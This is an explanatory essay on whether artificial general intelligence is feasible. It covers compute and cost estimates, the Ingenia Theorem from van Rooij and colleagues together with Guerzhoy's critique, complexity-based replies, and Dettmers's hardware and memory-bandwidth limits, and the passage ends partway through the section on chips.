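# Is Artificial General Intelligence Feasible? Computing Requirements and the Comparison with Interstellar Travel

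## What it means to say that general AI is possible but not feasible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess or translation program, which does one job. Several large companies say AGI is their goal. People disagree about whether they can reach it, how soon, and even whether they already have.

Some sceptics take a middle position. They grant that a machine could have general intelligence, and they doubt that anyone can build one, because the job would take more computation, energy or money than people could ever muster. Put as an argument, the position runs:

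1. AGI is possible in principle: neither logic nor the laws of physics rule it out.
2. Building it takes some quantity of resources, R.
3. People can supply at most some quantity, A.
4. R is far larger than A.
5. So nobody will build AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but R and A are hard to estimate. R has to be the resources needed for the least demanding route to AGI, including routes nobody has thought of yet. A has to be the most that people could supply, now or by some stated date. The sceptic therefore needs a lower bound on R and an upper bound on A. Most estimates of R cover one known method, so they give only an upper bound. Industry figures cover what companies have already built, so they give only a lower bound on A.

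### Five questions that run together

The question of whether general AI is "possible" can mean at least five different things, and much of the disagreement arises because people answer one version of the question with evidence about another.

One question is whether AGI is logically possible, since some programs are not. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a nearly as strong claim against AGI. They argue that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain well enough to predict it. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that they never prove other kinds of theory cannot exist.

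A ship that travels faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible. General intelligence appears to be physically possible, since brains are physical objects and have it, but this doesn't show that chips can have it too. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the main sceptics about AGI. In an older forum comment, Dettmers wrote that the brain, on about 20 watts, packs in computation many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more densely than any classical computer people will ever design, and that silicon arranged that way would overheat.

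General AI might be possible but not feasible because building it is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it has a solution in principle but every method of finding it takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest tour of 60 cities has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ tours to choose from, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far too many to check. Ordinary software still finds the shortest tour quickly, because it doesn't check them all and because most maps are much easier than the worst case. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that learning human-like AI from data is intractable in this sense.

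A general AI project could be tractable and still cost more than any one company could pay. In a March 2026 podcast with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the host put the rent on one gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that rate, a project that needed a hundred gigawatts for a year would cost $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

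Someone can think AGI is feasible, and even probable eventually, but unlikely by a given date, such as the end of this decade. Irpan (2024), for example, gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. This revised a 2020 forecast that gave a 10% chance by 2035 and had the same dates for 50% and 90%.

If general AI were logically or physically impossible, that would settle every later question about its feasibility. Showing that it is intractable doesn't quite settle them, because intractability describes how the computing resources required grow with the size of the problem, and the size somebody actually needs may be small enough to handle. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that trivially simple cases of their problem may be solvable, but they argue that situations of human-level complexity are not simple and would require astronomical resources.

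### What the machine has to do

R has no value until somebody says what counts as AGI, and the main parties to this dispute mean different things by it.

Van Rooij and colleagues take AGI to be domain-general in the way a person is. A person can play chess, reason about why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the scene in a novel. They consider one way of building such a system, machine learning from records of what people do in different situations, and their formal test of success is whether the system's behaviour resembles human behaviour. A machine that did the same work but behaved unlike any person might fail that test.

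Rapaport says that one system *simulates* another if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and *emulates* it if it also does the task in the same way, perhaps down to the same data structures. Landgrebe and Smith require an emulation of the brain with the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which greatly increases R. Rapaport doubts that this is a reasonable goal, or that many AI researchers share it. People vary in intelligence, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere in the human range. Similarly, a self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, but it doesn't have to avoid them all.

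Dettmers defines AGI as able to do everything people can do, including economically useful physical work, so R has to cover robots and whatever it takes to train them. Many forecasters leave out physical work and ask only about jobs that are mainly non-physical, which would take far fewer resources to automate. Irpan defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) drops the idea of a general faculty. On that account, AGI makes little sense as a scientific goal but is coherent as a package of technology that covers enough tasks to make human intelligence uneconomic, much as word processors eliminated an enormous amount of specialised labour.

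Cognitive and physical work also overlap more than they seem to. *The AI industrial explosion* points out that people already drive cars, operate factories and perform surgery from a distance. A system with a remote operator's skills could do the same with the right equipment. If that's right, a system that met the forecasters' requirement would also meet much of Dettmers's, and the remaining obstacle would be the cost of the machinery.

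Another approach defines AGI without a list of tasks. Bennett (2025), in _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence_, calls the human-level standard intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. He also presents the view of the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is the ability to generalise and acquire new skills, and that AGI is a system that does this at least as well as a human. A machine with many skills could still fall short of this definition if it learned each one slowly and with a lot of resources.

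Under the loosest definitions of AGI, R is already smaller than A. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared in 2026, for the second time that year, that AGI had arrived. His claim calls for caution because he is selling GPUs, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. But it shows that a claim of infeasibility can't be assessed without a definition of AGI.

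### Counting the computation

The most discussed resource is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a job's size in total FLOP, and the two are easy to confuse.

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs fit a body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

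Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but spends much of its time waiting for data, so it averages 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the total comes to

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Every factor in that line can change. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips per cluster has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of runs by about 1.5 and the speed of the chips by about 1.4. The 40% figure for chip use is also open to argument. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads the company's team writing low-level software for AI chips, holds that the industry vastly underuses the chips it has and that designing software and hardware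 together will yield the next tenfold gain in performance. In the example, perfect use of the chips would multiply the total by 2.5, so the rest of Fu's factor of ten would have to come from somewhere else.

Whether a factor of ten matters depends on the size of the gap. If AGI needed 10³⁰ FLOP, the example run would fall short by about four orders of magnitude. Heffernan puts the recent growth of training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year, which would close that gap in six years. If AGI needed 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the gap would be fourteen orders of magnitude, and the same growth would have to continue for twenty years. The cost of electricity alone would stop it before then. The phrase "far larger" in the sceptic's fourth premise therefore needs a number, because even a thousandfold shortfall may only mean a delay.

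### Finding a design and running it

R also combines three requirements that behave very differently: the resources needed to find a working design (including those used on designs that fail), to train the final model, and to run it.

Anyone who can afford to train a model like the one in the example can also afford to run it, because each use takes far less computation than training. By a common rule of thumb, a language model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP to train on each token (a word or piece of a word) and about 2N FLOP to produce one. If the model in the example has 500 billion parameters, its training budget covers about 23 trillion tokens, and each token it produces afterwards takes 10¹² FLOP. In theory, the cluster that trained it could produce eight million tokens a second, enough for many copies to work at once. Real systems produce far fewer, because chips generating text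 sit idle while data arrives from memory. Total use still requires a lot of computation, and Heffernan expects inference to account for roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

The work of finding a design is the hardest requirement to estimate. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) gives a small example, describing how Dettmers's group set out to make AI programs that fix bugs in software. They started with 32 chips and tried three ways of generating training data. The first split the task into searching the code and editing it, which worked, but the editing half took as many resources as doing everything at once. The second planted bugs in correct code and trained on attempts to repair them. The third told a model that a piece of correct code contained a bug, and trained on whatever improvements it came up with. This last method can specialise a mid-sized model for a private body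 of code in only a couple of chip-days. That figure leaves out the work of finding the method. Dettmers began working on such agents in August 2024 and published in January 2026, with months lost to illness.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is about how hard it is to find a program for general intelligence. They let their imaginary engineer assume that the finished program runs quickly. A common reply to the sceptics, that the brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, therefore does not address this difficulty. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on little power, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find the design.

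Dettmers's physical argument applies more broadly, because searching, training and running all require moving data. Turck (2026) summarises the argument in *The End of GPU Scaling?* as the claim that physical realities, such as the demands of moving data in and out of memory, constrain progress.

Some estimates of R leave out the search. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) makes the openly optimistic assumption that "scale is all you need", meaning that the design already exists and only has to be made larger. Even so, it reports significant uncertainty about how much scale AGI would need, and considers models with 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters.

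### The starship comparison and the kinds of evidence

Sceptics often compare AGI to interstellar travel, which they describe as possible in principle but out of reach in practice. No law of physics forbids sending people to another star, but the nearest is a little over four light-years away, and the trip would take more than seventy thousand years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. Going much faster would take more energy than anyone can supply. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same argument with flying pigs, in a line that van Rooij and colleagues use as an epigraph: "possible in principle bakes no bread." The comparison shows that the first and fourth premises can both be true, but it doesn't give a value of R for AGI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a similar point about fruit flies. Their populations can double in days, which proves that physical things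 can grow that fast but is, on its own, weak evidence that an AI-driven economy would.

Values for R have to come from elsewhere. A mathematical proof could set a lower bound on R, which is what the sceptic needs, if it addresses the problem engineers face. Estimates based on the brain and evolution suggest how much computation one working design needs to run and how much one very slow search used. Measurements of existing systems show how much ability has increased with each additional order of magnitude of compute.

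A depends on how much calculation a joule of energy or a square centimetre of silicon can yield, which physics limits, and on how fast companies can add computing capacity, which industry data show. Patel's three bottlenecks, logic chips, memory and power, all limit A. Better algorithms lower R and better use of existing chips raises A, so an estimate that counts the same improvement on both sides will make AGI look closer than it is. Surveys ask experts for a date, which combines R, A and each respondent's own definition of AGI in a single number.

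## Mathematical arguments that human-like AI cannot be learned in realistic time

A mathematical proof could settle the dispute in the sceptic's favour, because no later invention would undo it. Van Rooij and colleagues believe they have such a proof, which concerns how fast the work of training an AI grows as the situations it has to handle become more complex.

### How running time grows

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of cities on a salesman's route or the number of bits in a file. A method that takes n³ steps has a polynomial running time, and doubling n makes the work eight times larger. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps has an exponential running time, and adding one to n doubles the work. The table gives running times for the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier training example, which averages 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

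| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.14 seconds |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 42 hours |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 years |
| 120 | 1,728,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 5 billion years |

In theory, the cluster would finish any of the n³ jobs in less than a trillionth of a second. Faster hardware barely helps with the exponential jobs, since a cluster a thousand times as fast could only handle an n about ten higher in the same time.

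Computer scientists therefore use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "practical". There are exceptions. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but would take the same cluster 5,000 years at n = 2, while an exponential method is practical if n stays small.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. In sudoku, for example, anyone can check a completed grid, but filling one in seems to require trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

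Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. According to Quanta Magazine, if they were the same, some algorithm would make it trivial to break the best encryption and automate theorem proving. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, and they rely on that belief when they call an NP-hard problem intractable.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They let her collect as many records as she likes of what people do in different situations, at no cost and with no errors or irrelevant details. They also let her use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. For the sake of argument, they accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person must exist.

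Real engineers have none of Dr. Ingenia's advantages. Much of their data is text scraped from the internet, and they often don't know who wrote it or in what situation. The argument is that the task is at least as hard for everyone else as it is for her, so if it is hopeless for her, it must be hopeless for them too.

They call her task AI-by-Learning. She receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. She has to find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

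Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the distribution of human behaviour. Each sample from it pairs a situation s with something a person might do in that situation, and both are strings of 0s and 1s.
- n is the greatest length of a situation string, which serves as the measure of how complex the situations are.
- K is the length of the longest program Dr. Ingenia has room to store. She can buy more memory, which gives her a larger K.
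- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the success rate of an algorithm that picks behaviours at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat random picking.
- δ(n) is the probability that her learning method produces a good enough A at all, since she might draw unhelpful samples.

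Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed number d, they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough.

Suppose 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation. Picking at random then succeeds 1.5625% of the time. If each situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and d is 2, the required margin over chance is one in a million, so an algorithm that succeeds 1.5626% of the time passes. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to produce such an algorithm once in a million attempts.

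The result would not be human-like. The standard is deliberately low, because a proof that even this is infeasible would also rule out anything more ambitious. It would probably rule out other routes to AGI too, because a machine that could do a person's work, however it acquired the ability, could presumably predict people's behavior slightly better than chance.

### The proof

The proof relies on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that exactly one of two cases holds:

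- In the perfect case, some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- In the chance case, no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)). Here δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and δ = ½, the most that any program can gain over a coin flip is about one in three billion.

The solver has to work out which case holds. The cases are very different, but there are about 2ᵏ programs to consider, and trying a great many of them without success doesn't rule out that a perfect one exists. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use it only because it is hard, and they acknowledge that it is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human thought.

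They then argue by contradiction. Suppose somebody had a learning method, M, that solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. That person could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", set K equal to k, and give the samples to M.
2. Take the program that M produces and count how often it predicts y correctly on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
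4. If the best program beats a coin flip by a non-negligible margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of finding one that beats chance. If that probability is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the chance case, no program has a noticeable advantage, so M can't produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer almost every time, and it runs in polynomial time.

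But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so no such procedure should exist, and therefore M can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call the result that AI-by-Learning is intractable the Ingenia Theorem. Because the procedure uses random samples and is occasionally wrong, the theorem has to assume that even methods of this kind can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. This is a slightly stronger assumption than that P and NP differ. Most experts believe it as well, though nobody has proved it.

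### What the authors infer from it

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that calling AGI inevitable is a contradiction. Building a human-like AI, they say, amounts to searching for it among all possible programs, and anyone who claims that the search is bound to succeed must have a tractable way to carry it out. They argue that the theorem shows no such method can exist.

They also conclude that no existing system is even approximately human-like. They reason that companies with limited time to build a system must either use a tractable method or stop an intractable one early, and that neither can solve AI-by-Learning. They call the resulting systems "decoys" and expect them to seem human in casual tests but fail stricter ones, citing research on speech recognition and language in which this happened. In their view, the number of situations in which decoys go wrong will remain exponentially large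 however much the systems improve.

They extend the argument to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these can also deal with an unlimited range of situations. They don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece either. If engineers could make all the parts and assemble them in realistic time, they could make the whole in realistic time, which the theorem rules out.

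Showing that AGI is not inevitable is much weaker than proving that it is infeasible. An oil company can find oil without a method that is guaranteed to find it under any landscape in a reasonable time, and engineers might likewise build AGI without a guaranteed method. The paper also makes the stronger claim that a system anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. That follows only if the theorem applies to human behaviour in particular.

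### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He argues that the letter D stands for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time.

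The proof needs the broader meaning because M must work on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any such distribution. But Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on records of what people do. Her method could succeed on those and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction.

The appendix to the original paper does require M to learn no matter what the distribution is. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works with this requirement, but points out that the problem then becomes learning any efficiently computable function from examples, which has little to do with AGI. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some such functions can't be learned.

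Such demands are common in the mathematics of learning. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard model requires a learner to work for every function in a class and every distribution of examples. A method can fail this worst-case standard because of distributions that never arise in practice.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and what people write mostly follows the rules of grammar. Guerzhoy's example of a process that could generate unlearnable data is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that a computer can carry out quickly but nobody can feasibly reverse. Guerzhoy says nobody has shown that unlearnable data arises naturally in human behaviour.

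He also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the conclusion becomes that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to test image recognition. Programs have been learning to do this since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning the easy task of sorting pictures into dark and light ones by their average brightness.

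Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues make a mistake when they infer that human behaviour is hard to learn because arbitrary distributions are. One could make the same mistake about SAT, a well-known logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether any combination of truth values for some true-or-false statements meets a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if every condition involves at most two of the statements, the puzzle is an instance of 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it quickly. So the fact that SAT is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular SAT puzzle is hard.

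This undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's difficulties set a lower bound on everyone else's. She has perfect data and a low bar for success, which make her task easier than a real engineer's. But her method must also work on every distribution, which makes the task harder. Her task could therefore be harder overall than the real one.

Applying NP-hardness to a single distribution raises a related problem. The paper accepts that some algorithm behaves like a person. If that algorithm handles situations of any length, then one very fast "learning method" for human behaviour is to ignore the data and print out the algorithm. Engineers can't use this method, because nobody knows what to print, but NP-hardness concerns only how long a method takes to run, and this one takes almost no time. A theorem about the difficulty of learning therefore has to specify a whole family of distributions that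 the learner must be ready for. It would be relevant to AGI only if that family realistically described what engineers don't know about people.

### Could someone repair the proof?

One possible defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and her co-authors seem to consider this restriction important, but argues that it excludes too little, because it still allows distributions full of garbled strings that people would hardly ever produce. He would be very interested in a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, but the original paper doesn't contain one.

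Another defence would be to find human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps records of their behaviour include the inputs and outputs of every possible program, some of which nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. The learning problem may become easier if the records include these notes, and artificial if they don't. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this shows nothing interesting about whether machines can learn to think. Most of the algorithms people follow may also already exist as code, which could be included in the training data.

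A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method find some patterns more easily than others. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is better than any other across all possible problems, but methods differ greatly on particular problems. The first networks to do well on ImageNet were convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

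A method with the right biases might learn human behaviour quickly even if a blind search would take far too long. Nobody knows whether engineers will find such a method. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one, and claims only that nobody has proved it mathematically impossible.

He also doesn't claim to have shown that a machine can feasibly learn human behaviour, or that nobody could repair the proof. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia Theorem, published his critique in 2026.

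Guerzhoy is right on the central point. The theorem applies to learners that must work on any distribution, and nothing in the proof connects it to the distribution of human behaviour. It therefore gives no lower bound on R, the resources that AGI requires.

### Testing the theorem's low bar on language

The low bar also makes the theorem easy to compare with experience. In next-word prediction, the situation is the document so far and the behaviour is the next word. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a random guess matches the writer's choice once in 50,000 times, while a program that always guesses "the" in English is right about once in twenty times. Other words would often have been natural too, and counting them as correct raises both success rates.

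This simple program beats chance by a wide margin, however long the document is. A document of 100,000 words takes more than a million bits to store, so n is large by the theorem's definition. Language models predict text far better than this program does. Both succeed because people use some words much more often than others and in regular patterns. In the chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of the permitted size can find a pattern that would let it do meaningfully better than chance.

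Van Rooij and colleagues expected their result to seem at odds with people's experience of AI. They answer that existing systems don't meet even the low standard in the theorem, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough.

The claim that existing systems miss the low standard doesn't hold up for language. It is deduced from the theorem, so it can't be used as evidence that the theorem applies to human behaviour. The strict tests cited in the paper show that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't make, but a system can make many such mistakes and still do far better than random guessing.

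A better reply would be that predicting the next word in a document is only a small part of what people do. Scraped text leaves out most of the situation its writer was in, and predicting words is not the same as having the human capacity for language. This is a reasonable objection to calling language models human-like, but it doesn't save the theorem, which is supposed to rule out even a slight advantage over chance.

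Language models meet this bar, but that isn't evidence that AGI is feasible either, since a program that can only output "the" also meets it. General intelligence would require much higher levels of performance, and the theorem cannot distinguish between those levels, so it doesn't settle whether learning from data can produce general intelligence.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved an older result of the same kind about neural networks in 1989. They studied a network with only three nodes, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP) to decide whether any settings of the network fit a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers can now routinely train networks with billions of parameters because they don't need a perfect fit and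 their data are not the worst possible data.

The Ingenia Theorem is harder to dismiss because it already allows for very imperfect results. This matters for a more general reply to arguments from complexity, *Complexity no Bar to AI* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The essay responds to earlier arguments by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. Naam argued that designing a mind probably gets disproportionately harder as the mind gets more intelligent, so AI would not rapidly improve itself. Myhrvold argued that there will always be work for people because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers.

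Gwern replies that results about complexity usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer to every instance of a problem, including the worst. In practice there are many ways around this:

- People can accept an answer that is close to the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.
- They can use a method that makes random choices and is sometimes wrong, and run it several times.
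- They can rely on typical cases being easier than the worst case. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities.
- They can specialise in the kind of data they actually have.
- They can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be a worse driver than a person, but its owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

Accepting approximate answers or using randomised methods would not avoid the Ingenia Theorem, because its proof covers algorithms that barely beat chance and learning methods that nearly always fail. Considering only typical cases or using specialised methods does avoid it, for the reasons Guerzhoy gives. Changing the problem also avoids it, if an AI can become generally capable through training that the theorem doesn't cover, such as practice on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

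*Complexity no Bar to AI* also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that the limits on computers plausibly apply to brains too. People handle large NP-hard problems with rules of thumb that work well enough, rather than solving them exactly, and a machine with equally good rules could match them. For example, working out which player should win from a given Go position is at least as hard as any problem in NP when the board can be any size, yet programs now play Go much better than people do.

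None of this shows how much computation AGI would take. Gwern acknowledges that complexity classes offer little guidance in either direction, and that deriving a limit on AI from computing resources requires examining in detail how data, algorithms and computing power translate into ability.

### What the existence of people shows

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, offers another argument against intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, as some computer scientists already do, than to believe in such an event.

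But there are other options. Even if the problem is intractable, evolution might have solved one instance of it by using a whole planet for billions of years. Evolution also wasn't solving Dr. Ingenia's problem, because there were no records of human behaviour to learn from before humans existed.

A child learns to talk and behave like other people within a few years, largely from examples. If thought is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then the child is using a learning method, and their theorem is supposed to cover every learning method. Evolution has prepared children's brains for this task, as a defender of the theorem could point out, but that means the right inductive bias can make human behaviour learnable. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be for engineers to find such a bias.

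### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith argue against AGI on the grounds that it would have to be a mathematical model of human intelligence that runs on a computer. The brain and nervous system, which produce human intelligence, form a complex system. Energy constantly flows through such a system, its parts change as they interact, and its behavior depends on its history and surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no mathematical model can reproduce this behavior. Their argument doesn't depend on running times.

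They think machine learning faces the same obstacle. It finds regularities in a sample of past behaviour, and these are useful only if future behaviour follows them too. They argue that no sample is representative, because people keep encountering new situations and responding in new ways. Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that representative samples are available, and give Dr. Ingenia unlimited samples from the distribution on which they will test her program. A flaw in one argument therefore doesn't affect the other.

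Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith rule out AGI only with current mathematics, and he considers it an open research question whether thought is computable. He also doubts that an AGI has to emulate the brain with provable reliability. The weather, like the brain, is a complex system, and nobody can forecast whether it will rain in a given town on a given afternoon six months from now. But a computer model can generate six months of realistic weather, with plausible storms and dry spells. Similarly, an AGI wouldn't have to predict what any particular brain will do next, only respond to new situations about as well as a competent person might.

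If Rapaport is right, the brain's complexity is a reason to expect AGI to be difficult, but Landgrebe and Smith don't offer a way to convert that difficulty into an amount of computation, energy or money.

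## Limits set by energy and computer chips

Every operation on a computer chip uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat, all of which engineers can measure. Sceptics who argue from physics can therefore estimate how much energy, space and cooling people can supply, whereas they couldn't make such estimates from the arguments about complexity.

Dettmers makes a detailed case of this kind in a December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that people who expect AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process whose costs can't fall much further. He isn't hostile to existing AI, and a month later he disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the post's text from his dictation.

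### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

In Dettmers's account, a computer does useful work by moving information to one place and combining it there. Smaller transistors let computers combine information with very few resources, but they have helped much less with moving it, because the data still has to cross the chip.

A processor keeps the data it is using in several levels of small memory called caches. These all rely on the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because much of their data lies further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a bare wire, but chip designers put amplifiers along longer wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. Moving data over long distances still takes much more time and energy than moving it over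 short ones.

Nvidia's conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives energy figures for chips made with an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching the instruction and the numbers takes 30 picojoules, about 95% of the total.

Engineers responded by making chips do more work per fetch. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. The block operation takes 110 picojoules, so the same 30 picojoules of fetching is only about a fifth of the total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Tensor Cores did 64 multiply-and-add steps at a time. On those figures, the energy per step fell from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2. Engineers can't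 repeat that saving, because eliminating the fetching would cut the remaining energy by only about a fifth.

Most of a large model's parameters don't fit on the processor, so it has to read them from separate memory chips. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to do roughly 300 operations with each byte it reads.

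To run at top speed, the H100 must do about 300 operations for each byte it moves, and only some jobs allow that. Multiplying two n × n tables of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, or up to n/3 operations per byte. The H100 can therefore run at top speed if n is above about 900, and training involves tables at least that large. But a model that writes text for one user has to read every two-byte parameter to produce each token, and does only two operations with it. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about a third of 1% of its top speed. Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once and reading each parameter once for all of them. Dettmers points out that running a large model efficiently therefore requires many users.

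Over the longer run, memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s, while the size and speed of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, that makes arithmetic about 130 times faster and memory about 8 times larger and faster. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a single chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that speed would be useless because no memory could supply data fast enough.

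### Did chips peak in 2018?

Dettmers claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his view, later gains came from features that engineers could add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, a unit that moves data while the chip calculates, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and less time to move, but a 4-bit number can't be shortened much further. Dettmers, who has researched which short formats work best, says any further change would trade memory against speed.

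Some evidence supports him. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density at the best price stagnated more than a decade ago, although the densest chips at any price kept improving. Nvidia claims that a single chip became a thousand times faster at running AI models in ten years. Its chart of that progress labels the steps with features similar to those on Dettmers's list. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, and say that mixing numbers of different lengths nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

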